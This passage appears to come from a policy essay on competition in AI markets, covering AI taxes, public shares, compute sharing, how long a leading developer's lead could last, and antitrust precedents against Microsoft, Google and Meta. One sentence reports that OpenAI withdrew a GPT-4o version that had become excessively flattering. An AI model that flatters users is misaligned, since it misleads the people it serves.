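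A token tax would fall on every developer, including the challengers. It could help the leading firm if a challenger's model needed more tokens to do the same job. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a windfall profits tax separately from taxes on tokens, revenue, chips and electricity. Of these, only the windfall tax depends on a company's profits.

### Public shares in AI companies

A government can also take shares instead of money. If it owned half of the leading firm and the firm paid out all its profit, the government would receive $2.5 billion a year, the same as from a 50 percent profit tax. Unlike a tax, shares can also give the government votes in the firm.

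In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman proposed that companies above a certain size give 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares, to a fund that would pay every adult citizen. In April 2026 his company, OpenAI, suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

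In June President Trump said he would discuss public stakes with AI companies. His administration had already taken shares in Intel and IBM, but Stan found no legal mechanism for the wider plan (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). By July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the American government a 5 percent stake (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At the $850 billion valuation Stan gives, that stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American.

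Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan that month. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The fund would start by paying everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year.

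It is doubtful that the fund could make this payment. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and because the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends altogether. That is more than the roughly $630 billion that all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

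Public ownership could also make the government less keen on competition. Suppose a second company developed equally good AI and drove the price of an insurance check from $9 to $4. Insurers would save $5 billion a year, but a public fund that owned half of the leading firm would lose $2.5 billion. The same government would decide whether to approve the leading firm's mergers. A fund with a 5 percent stake would lose only $250 million, which is easier to ignore.

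The Sanders fund would also own half of every large AI company. If one company cut its price to win customers from another, the fund would lose at least as much on the second company as it gained on the first. The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that American air fares were 3 to 7 percent higher on typical routes because the same investors owned shares in competing airlines. Later researchers disputed the result. The commissioners would have to serve the public as well as the fund, so they could vote for lower prices, but each price cut would shrink voters' payments.

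One part of the bill could reduce market power. A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the fund received shares only in the AI business. The company running Google's search engine would then have less reason to favour Google's AI. But Sanders included the rule to make the tax work, and it would not affect the leading firm, which has no other business.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, consider a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. Both arguments are about who should own and benefit from the technology, and they can be right even if the leading firm keeps 90 percent of its market and goes on charging $9.

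### What it costs to share chips

Money from the leading firm helps others build a rival model only if someone spends it on that. Computing power is closer to what a developer needs, but when the firm's data centres are full, any chip time it gives away reduces what it can use itself.

Lending chips costs the firm much less when they are idle. Insurers probably send most of their claims during office hours, so the firm might lend chips at night for little more than the price of electricity. That would suit researchers, whose experiments can wait, but not a competitor that has to check claims during the day.

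The case for sharing computing power also depends on how scarce chips are. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) reports that demand for AI computing often exceeds supply. A competitor may then be unable to buy enough chips at a reasonable price, and a duty to share could substantially help it compete. If chips are plentiful, the competitor can rent them from a cloud company, and the duty amounts to a subsidy.

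### Reserved capacity

The most direct scheme would make the firm set aside part of its computing power for others. American cable television offers a precedent. A 1984 law made cable companies with 55 or more channels reserve 15 percent of them for independent programmers. The companies chose what to charge, and few programmers leased the channels, so in 1992 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to set maximum prices. A reserved share of chips would need the same kind of price control.

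A regulator would then have to decide who gets the chips. Suppose the leading firm trains each model on 100,000 chips for three months and has to reserve a tenth of them. If one competitor gets all 10,000, it would need two and a half years to complete the same training run, by which time the leading firm could have trained ten new models. If ten competitors get 1,000 each, the run would take each of them 25 years. In practice, competitors would train smaller models or rent more chips elsewhere, but the regulator would still face a trade-off. Spreading the chips thinly is fair but creates no serious competitor, and to create one, officials would have to pick the leading firm's future rival.

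University researchers could do useful work with far fewer chips. They might discover and publish how the leading firm makes its AI so cheap, though they would not compete for insurers' business. In the example, nine companies spent $2 billion each and failed, so knowledge is scarcer than chips. Reserving capacity for researchers could therefore do more for competition than giving it to a struggling competitor, although nobody could predict when the benefit would come.

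### Compute neutrality

Under a rule Slawson calls compute neutrality, a cloud company must rent out its chips without favouring its own AI or a partner's. A competitor still pays the full price and isn't guaranteed any amount of computing power. Slawson wants cloud companies to behave as if they cared only about the profit from renting out computers.

Slawson would change American law so that a cloud company could be liable for turning away a new customer, not only for dropping an old one. A plaintiff would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that harming rivals was one motive for the refusal, whereas courts now tend to excuse a company that can offer any other plausible reason. He would also limit how long contracts can last when a developer pays for computing with access to its models, because regulators cannot easily tell whether such a price is fair.

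The difficult case is a cloud company that keeps chips for itself. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, a company that holds back 10,000 chips gives up about $175 million a year. It may be doing this to improve its own model or to deny computing power to a competitor. Slawson would make AI companies tell regulators how much computing power each model used and how well it performed. Regulators would then have a reason to investigate a company that kept adding chips to a model that had stopped improving.

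This test could easily mislead a regulator. Slawson cites predictions from 2023 that larger training runs would soon bring little benefit. Developers have since built far better models with far more computing power. A regulator who believed those predictions might have treated a sensible investment as an attempt to harm competitors.

Neutrality reduces market power when a cloud company has been using its chips to protect its own AI. It would do little about the leading firm if that firm rents computers like everyone else, because nobody is being refused chips.

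### Public computing

Governments can buy chips themselves instead of taking anything from the firm. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended a National AI Research Resource, which would give American researchers access to computers, data and software, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation began a pilot a year later, partly with donations. Nvidia offered $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits.

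California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. A 2025 law directed a group of experts to plan a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, and report by January 2027, but even the planning depended on funding from the legislature.

These programmes are small compared with the leading developers. The full national resource would cost about $430 million a year, so it would take more than four years to spend as much as one of the ten companies spent on its single attempt. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 advanced chips. Even if it did no other work, it would need about four and a half years to complete the training run that takes the leading firm three months. Such machines can support hundreds of research projects, but they are too small to support a competitor at the frontier.

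A larger programme could make economic sense. Private investors may refuse to fund a second model because competition could push the price down to cost and leave them with no profit. Insurers would still gain from a second model, by up to $3 billion a year in the earlier break-up example, which would be worth about $30 billion today if it lasted. If a government spent $2 billion on computing for a one-in-ten chance of such a competitor, the expected benefit to insurers would be $3 billion. That gain would come out of the leading firm's profit, and society would pay for training twice, but the firm would lose customers only to a competitor that served them just as well.

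The OECD suggests that competition authorities could argue for public computing for a related reason, to help smaller developers overcome economies of scale. If chips are scarce, though, government purchases leave fewer for everyone else. As a last resort, Slawson proposes a national company that would design and make chips, then sell them in a way that kept cloud computing competitive. He writes that a chip factory costs around $10 billion and takes several years to set up, and that only one company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

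### A share of compute for everyone

In a May 2024 interview, Altman wondered whether people might one day receive "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Everyone would own a share of the computing power behind a future AI model, and could use it, sell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research.

Each person's share would be tiny if it came from one ordinary company. If the leading firm gave 340 million Americans the use of a tenth of its 100,000 chips, each person would get about 15 minutes of chip time a year, worth around 50 cents at $2 an hour. Sharing all the time on a fleet of 10 million chips would give each person about 258 hours, worth around $500. That is a meaningful sum, but it would be simpler for the government to send people $500.

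The argument for handing out chip time is that it might become more valuable as AI does, so people would automatically share in the gains. But its value might also fall, since new chips soon make old ones much less valuable. A right to a fixed fraction of all computing power would hold its value better than a right to a fixed number of hours.

Most people have no use for 258 hours on a data-centre chip, so they would sell. The effect on competition would depend on who bought the hours. A challenger could buy millions of shares through a broker and train a rival model. But the leading firm earns more from each hour than anybody else, so it could outbid the challenger and end up with the same chips as before. People would then receive money from the firm every year, but its market power would stay the same unless the rules stopped it from buying.

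## Whether one firm's lead would last

Every tool described so far has a drawback, such as duplicated research, weaker incentives or years of litigation. These drawbacks are worth accepting only if the leading firm would otherwise stay ahead for a long time. If a rival could check insurance claims for $5 by next year, competition would bring the leader's $9 price down before most courts had set a trial date.

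In 2023 a Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had much protection from new competitors. Vipra and Korinek disagreed in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). They expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among less capable models.

### Why a lead might last

The basic argument is that the average cost of a query keeps falling as use grows, because the training cost is spread over more queries (Narechania 2022, *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*). In the earlier example, the leading firm spends $2 billion a year on training, or $2 for each of its billion tasks, and another $2 per task on running the system. A newcomer with the same costs that charged $9 per task would need to sell about 286 million tasks a year to break even, or about 26 percent of the 1.11 billion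 that the whole market buys.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add that one model can serve many industries. Adapting a model to a new use costs much less than training it, so a firm that leads in insurance might enter law or accounting more cheaply than a specialist could. It could also enter these markets worldwide. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that companies can sell AI anywhere through the cloud, but accepts that their power depends on how hard it is for others to catch up.

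How many developers can survive depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models has roughly tripled every year. Suppose ten developers could cover their training costs today. If those costs triple each year while the money available to pay them only doubles, there will be room for fewer than seven developers next year and fewer than two after four years. If the money quadruples each year instead, there will be room for more than ten. Korinek and Vipra did not know whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

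They also warn that fierce competition may not last. Many online platforms entered their markets in the early 2000s and lost money for years, hoping to win a monopoly, until only one or a few were left in each market. In 2024 AI developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, and the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had already made takeover-like deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google respectively.

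### What it costs to catch up

Goldstein and Salib reply that a challenger needs only a model that comes close to the best one soon after it appears. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that spends far less can still do nearly as well.

They describe this as training costs halving, but it is true only of a fixed level of performance. Another study in their footnotes found that the cost of training the largest models was doubling every eight months. If both trends hold and today's best model costs F to train, matching the best model of m months ago costs

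F × 2^(−m/8) × 2^(−m/8) = F × 2^(−m/4).

The first reduction applies because the best model at that time was cheaper to train, and the second because techniques have improved since. A developer four months behind pays half of F, and one a year behind pays an eighth. A company that is content to stay behind can follow cheaply, but catching up with the leader gets more expensive every year.

Some followers have done much better than the formula suggests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 148. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took about one-eleventh as much computing to train as GPT-5, while the eight-month trend implies about 60 percent as much. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, probably took more than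 80 times as much computing as Kimi and scored slightly lower. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but they suggest that heavy spending on computing does not guarantee a lead.

The best-known cheap follower is DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, which reported in late 2024 that training its V3 model had cost just over $5 million. OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure covers the chips for the final training run but leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this but say that OpenAI's figure has similar omissions and that anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million.

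That answer is fair for estimating what a later imitator would pay, but DeepSeek itself had to pay for the research. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. Goldstein and Salib are also careless with the comparison. They write at one point that V3 came a year after GPT-4 and cost a tenth as much, but it came 21 months later and, on their own figures, cost about a twentieth as much.

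Developers rarely publish the cost of their newest models. At DeepSeek's reported cost per calculation, the final training runs would have cost roughly $10 million for Kimi K2.5, $110 million for GPT-5 and $800 million for Grok 4. The best models of late 2026 probably cost more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4 came out.

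### Fixed costs and the size of the market

Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs are small compared with the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at $1 billion and the cost of answering ChatGPT users' questions at $5 billion, and compare these with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion.

These figures show that a company of OpenAI's size can afford a training run, but they don't rule out a natural monopoly, because one company would still be cheaper than two. If two companies split OpenAI's customers and each trained its own model, the total cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion. That is an increase of only about 17 percent, which competition could easily be worth.

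Even that claim depends on counting only one training run. Elsewhere in the essay, Goldstein and Salib say that the leading developers put all their profits, and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, into research and development. If staying at the frontier cost each company $10 billion a year instead of $1 billion, two companies would need $25 billion to serve customers who pay $13 billion, and even a single company would lose money.

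The same problem affects the competitive future they imagine, in which four AI companies in 2045 each have revenue of $10 trillion and a profit margin of about 1 percent, or $100 billion a year. If the cost of a training run kept tripling every year from $1 billion in 2025, it would pass $100 billion by 2030. Spending cannot triple forever, but if it grows for much longer, either margins will have to be wider or there will be fewer companies.

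### User data, habit and taste

A leader may also benefit from its customers' data. Narechania argued that the first company in a market gets recent, relevant data from real customers before anyone else does. It can use the data to improve its model, and the better model attracts more customers.

Goldstein and Salib think feedback from users matters much less now that models learn by attempting problems with answers a computer can check. Too much of it can even make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become excessively flattering. Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, add that developers can license data, collect it from the internet or generate it artificially.

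This argument is more convincing for mathematics than for insurance. A computer can check a calculation, but judging whether an insurer should have paid a claim often takes an experienced person. The leading firm's customers supply those judgements whenever they correct its work. Training on such feedback already works in some products. In 2025 the coding-software company Cursor trained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted its suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28 percent.

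Extra data usually helps less as a firm collects more of it. Suppose each tenfold increase in corrected insurance claims cuts an AI system's errors by a quarter. If a newcomer with a million corrected claims makes 4 errors in every 1,000 claims, the leading firm, with 100 million, makes 2.25. Once both have ten times as many corrected claims, they make 3 and about 1.7. The gap is then smaller, and some insurers would accept a few more errors for a lower price.

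Habit may protect a leader for longer than data does. GPT-4 was clearly the best model when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By November 2024, 17 developers had models that beat it, according to Abbott and Marar. Yet ChatGPT still had 61 percent of the chatbot market in December 2025, and Microsoft's Copilot, which also ran on OpenAI's models, had 13 percent. Habit was not the only reason, because OpenAI had kept improving its models. Insurers that spend millions on claims would compare prices more carefully than someone choosing a free chatbot.

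Differences between products make it less likely that one company will win everything. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model had set a record in mathematics, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 remained better at programming. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (November 2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. They also judged that Claude Fable 5.2 was not worth its price for many tasks.

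Narechania also accepted that differing tastes can keep several companies in a market, as when one music service recommends songs by genre and another by their lyrics. But specialisation could still produce several smaller monopolies. The leading firm needs to be far ahead only at checking claims.

### The race in late 2026

The lead in AI has often passed from one firm to another. ProPakistani (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch's index in June 2026 with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-6 Astra then overtook Anthropic's models. By late October it shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February.

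On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which uses different tests, ranked Fable 5.2 first and Astra second, ahead of Google's best model.

Open-weight models are further behind, but the size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by a British government institute. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

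| Source | What it tested | Published | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Semafor | Cyber capabilities | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
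| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | Undated | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | Undated | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably a better guide, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen and choose which results to publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks in the results that Moonshot published for its Kimi K3 model in July. Kimi beat Claude Fable 5, then about five weeks old, on 12 of them.

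Most of these lags also measure how long ago a closed model reached the same level, not how far ahead the best closed model is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, even though the best closed model had since moved well ahead of both. Epoch's four-month lag in May corresponded to a gap of eight points, which is more than six months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of about 15 points a year.

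Prices are falling even faster than the rankings are changing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15 percent of the cost per task. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if matching the leading firm's model costs $39 a task today, it would cost $3 a year later. The firm now spends $4 a task, $3 on its own model and $1 on the application around it.

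Yet customers still pay a great deal for the newest models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026 at more than $65 billion. OpenAI's was about $25 billion in March. The paper describes the two companies as a duopoly, although open-weight models can now do many of the same programming tasks.

Use is less concentrated than revenue. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API had handled in late March. Tokens from open-weight models are generally much cheaper, so they bring in less revenue.

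### AI that speeds up AI research

The pattern could change if better AI helps its owner build the next model, which Korinek and Vipra call an "intelligence feedback loop". A developer with better internal models makes faster progress, so its lead could keep growing unless new improvements become too hard to find.

Faster progress can widen the capability gap between two developers without lengthening the leader's lead in months. Suppose two developers have equally good staff and the same number of chips, each uses its own best model to build the next, and one is three months behind. The follower does in April what the leader did in January, however fast both are moving, so it stays three months behind. At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, three months of progress is just under 4 points. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be about 37 points, slightly more than the distance between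 the original GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. A model that far behind would not be a substitute for the leader's.

That advantage would probably be short-lived in checking insurance claims, because there is a limit to how good or cheap a check can usefully be, and the follower would reach it three months after the leader. The advantage could last much longer in scientific research, where there is no obvious limit. The lag itself would grow if the leader spent its extra profit on chips, or shrink if the follower could learn from the leader's products.

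It is unclear whether AI has started to speed up AI research in this way. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But according to The News International, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains.

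Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a developer may need more and more help from AI to keep the same pace. The October report deserves more weight because it relies on measurements, although they are the company's own. Neither statement is evidence that Google has gained on its competitors, which also use AI to write code.

### Unreleased models and scarce chips

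Public rankings omit most models that a developer keeps for itself. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos lasted only about two months, but another developer might keep its best model private for much longer. Competitors could not train on the model's answers, and outsiders might not know how good it was. The developer would lose the revenue from selling access, so keeping the model private makes sense only if the developer can earn more by using it in its own research or businesses.

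A shortage of chips could protect a leading firm even after others had matched its technology. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it for a billion tasks takes a lot of computing power, and in June Epoch AI reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Suppose a rival had equally good AI but enough chips for only 100 million tasks a year. It could sell them all at $8.90 each. The leading firm would lose $9 in revenue on each of those tasks and save $2 in running costs, so its profit would fall by $700 million a year, but it could keep charging everyone else $9.

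Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers also tend to prefer employers with plenty of computing power. A company short of chips may therefore struggle to hire the people who could help it use fewer.

### Signs of a durable lead

A four-month lead can last for years if the same company renews it with each new model. It is therefore most useful to track which company sets each new record. Between June and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic kept overtaking each other. If either stayed ahead alone for two years, through several generations of models, that would be good reason to expect its lead to continue.

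The gap between the leader and its followers should be measured in test scores as well as months, using private tests and comparing models at the same cost per task. If open-weight models still trailed by four months but the gap in scores had grown from 8 points to 30, the leader would have much more power over its customers.

Prices are more direct evidence of that power. OpenAI charges 20 percent less for GPT-6.2 Astra than it did for GPT-6 Astra, as one would expect from a company with close competitors. If a developer could keep its price and its customers for a year after a rival offered an equally good model at half the price, its position would no longer depend on having better AI.

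The main indicator of whether the firm's lead will last is the lowest cost at which any other firm can check a claim, which is now $10. If a rival cut that cost to $6 within two years and had enough chips to serve a large part of the market, competition would hold prices down almost as well as a price cap could. If the cost was still $10 after five years, waiting any longer would be hard to defend.

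None of these measurements would reveal a lead that a developer kept secret. To detect one, regulators would need test results for unreleased models and data on how much computing power each developer uses for its own research. Korinek and Vipra consider going further by requiring developers to disclose how they design their models, which would help competitors catch up. They accept, however, that safety might limit how much developers should share.

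## How courts have treated firms that were better and also excluded rivals

A firm's lead over its rivals would not by itself break American antitrust law, even if it lasted ten years. But the monopolists that governments take to court have usually both made a better product and kept rivals from reaching customers. Judges then have to decide how much of the monopoly is due to the exclusion, and that decision limits the remedies they can order.

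### Microsoft and the web browser

In the late 1990s Microsoft's Windows had more than 95 percent of the market for operating systems on personal computers with Intel-compatible chips. Customers had good reason to choose it, since it ran far more programs than any other system. Netscape's Navigator browser threatened that advantage because it worked on many operating systems and other programs could run on top of it. If developers wrote for the browser instead of Windows, customers could leave Windows without losing their programs. Sun Microsystems' Java, a programming language with its own supporting software, posed a similar threat.

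Microsoft responded partly by competing. It improved its own browser, Internet Explorer, and gave it away, and it wrote a version of the Java software that ran faster on Windows but was incompatible with Sun's. The leading opinion in the case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), from the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges found nothing unlawful in the free browser or the faster Java. They did condemn:

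- licences that stopped computer makers from removing Internet Explorer or promoting Navigator when a computer started up;
- deals in which internet providers such as AOL agreed to promote Internet Explorer and distribute very little of Navigator;
- a threat to stop making Office for Apple's computers unless Apple made Internet Explorer its default browser; and
- misleading developers into writing Java programs that would run only on Windows.

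The judges separated the lawful conduct from the unlawful with a test of up to four steps:

1. The plaintiff must show that the conduct harmed competition, and not just a competitor.
2. The monopolist can then offer a justification, such as lower costs or a better product.
3. The plaintiff can try to rebut the justification.
4. If the justification survives, the plaintiff must show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

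Microsoft argued that copyright let it set whatever licence terms it liked. The judges rejected this, saying that owning a baseball bat does not excuse what the owner does with it. But they let Microsoft ban computer makers from hiding the Windows desktop behind another company's interface, because hiding it would have drastically changed Microsoft's product and the ban did little harm to competition.

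Microsoft also argued that nobody had proved Navigator would have broken its monopoly. The trial judge had found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would already have created real competition, but the D.C. Circuit required only that Microsoft's conduct "reasonably appear capable" of contributing significantly to the monopoly. A stricter rule would encourage monopolists to crush new rivals before anyone could tell how good they might become.

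The appeals court required stronger proof for a break-up. In June 2000 the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, had ordered Microsoft to split into an operating systems company and an applications company. The appeals court cancelled that order a year later because Jackson had held no hearing on the evidence about remedies, had not explained how the split would restore competition, and had found some violations that did not survive the appeal. Before ordering another break-up, a judge would need "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly.

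The government gave up on the break-up and settled. In 2002 a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, freed computer makers to promote rival software. She also made Microsoft disclose technical information that other companies' programs needed to work with Windows, even though withholding it had not been part of the violation. Several states wanted more, but she refused to make Microsoft distribute Java, calling that "market engineering" because it favoured one competitor. She also refused to make it publish Internet Explorer's source code, because she considered that close to a forced sale. The appeals court upheld her decisions in 2004.

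### Google's default contracts

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in internet search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. But his opinion on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), repeats his earlier finding that skilled engineers, steady innovation and shrewd decisions had given Google the "industry's highest quality search engine".

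Google's violation was a set of contracts. In 2021 it paid phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers more than $26 billion, mostly to be the default search engine. Apple received about $20 billion in 2022. Companies selling Android phones generally could not install or promote a rival search engine, and the contracts lasted for years. About half of all American searches went through these defaults.

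Few people change a default, and those who never try another search engine may underestimate the alternatives. In a study Mehta cited, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to switch to Microsoft's Bing for two weeks. A third of those who accepted kept Bing afterwards, and nearly two-thirds of that group said it was better than they had expected.

The extra searches also gave Google more data. In 13 months it collected as many records of queries and clicks as Bing would in 17.5 years, and it used them to improve its results. Better results attracted more users and advertisers, and the revenue helped pay for the next round of contracts. The payments also gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine. Apple executive Eddy Cue said he could not disagree with that finding, although he thought Apple was unlikely to build one anyway because "Google does an amazing job".

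### Why Google kept Chrome

The government wanted Google to sell Chrome, its web browser, because copies that users had downloaded themselves accounted for another 20 percent of American searches. Mehta refused to order the sale in September 2025. The government had never claimed that Google broke the law by making its own search engine the default in its own browser. The case concerned only the American market, but over 80 percent of Chrome's users were outside the United States. Chrome also relied on Google's data centres and engineers, and Mehta doubted that a separate Chrome would be as good. Even the government's economist expected the sale to move only about 7 percent of the market to rivals.

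Mehta relied mainly on the reasoning in the Microsoft decision. Google argued that a court could do no more than ban the unlawful contract terms unless the government proved that Google would have lost its monopoly without them. Mehta rejected that argument, but held that a more drastic remedy requires stronger evidence that the violation maintained the monopoly. He found the evidence strong enough to order data sharing but not a forced sale, because Google's lawful work had also played an important part in maintaining its monopoly.

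This reasoning is partly circular. Mehta counted Google's quality as a lawful cause of its success, but he accepted that the contracts had supplied some of the data behind that quality. A monopolist that breaks the law for long enough can therefore present some of the resulting quality as merit. However, Google already had 80 percent of searches in 2009, near the start of the unlawful period, so the contracts cannot explain how it became dominant. They may explain why its share, which was 89 percent in 2020, never fell.

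Mehta also refused to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine, although he thought the case for doing so was sound. Apple and others might keep Google as the default anyway, saving Google billions of dollars. If they switched, they would probably earn less, and Mozilla feared that its Firefox browser could go out of business. Allcott and colleagues had estimated that making Bing the default on desktop browsers would leave consumers worse off overall, because many people who preferred Google would never switch back.

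Instead, Mehta banned exclusive contracts and limited payment deals to one year at a time. Google must also sell search results and advertisements to competitors, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own. The judgment lasts six years.

### Which data Google must share

The data-sharing order distinguishes between what Google learned from its users and what its engineers built.

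| Data | Must Google share it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of the web pages in its index, with duplicates, crawl dates, spam scores and device types | Yes, once, at the cost of supplying it | It helps rivals find useful pages, but they must still collect the contents themselves |
| Records of what users searched for and clicked, from two datasets | Yes, at least twice, up to a limit | The unlawful contracts helped Google collect far more of this than anyone else |
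| Scores for a page's quality and popularity | No | Quality scores come mostly from other sources, and the government did not show how far popularity scores depend on user data |
| Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things | No | It does not come mainly from users' searches |
| Data for training its Gemini AI models | No | The government did not show that search data had given Gemini an advantage |
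| Advertising data | No | The government did not show how sharing it would increase competition |

Google objected that competitors would free-ride on its work and that it would have less reason to innovate. In response, Mehta limited the number of disclosures and excluded the most heavily engineered data. He thought Google would keep investing anyway, because AI companies were threatening its main source of revenue, search advertising.

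To receive the data, a competitor must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete. Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia added a yearly check in the final judgment of December 2025, so that a company could not abandon its plan and keep the benefits.

### What generative AI changed

No witness at the first trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing in 2025, tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they used to get from search engines. Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and that AI was the likely cause.

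This led Mehta to broaden parts of the remedy. He applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini, so that Google could not repeat with chatbots what it had done with search. He also let AI developers such as OpenAI qualify for the shared data. Cue thought these companies could challenge Google if they had larger search indexes. OpenAI wanted its own index to answer 80 percent of queries, but the remaining 20 percent often require obscure pages that are hard to find.

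AI also made him more cautious. Investors had once avoided search companies, but were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Mehta hoped that Google would not simply outbid these better-funded challengers for default placement if they built superior products, so he saw less need to ban its payments. He was relying partly on a forecast, and admitted that forecasting was "not exactly a judge's forte". He said he might reconsider if competition did not recover.

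Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google argues competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law, and that this principle settles the case. Enforcers want the court to uphold the verdict but reverse the decision to allow payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

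### Meta and a market that changed

The FTC's case against Meta failed before the court considered a remedy. Meta, then called Facebook, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC sued in December 2020 to make Meta sell both companies, alleging that it had bought them to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family.

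In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The FTC sued under a law that lets a court act against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that the FTC therefore had to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, whatever power it might have had in 2012 or 2014.

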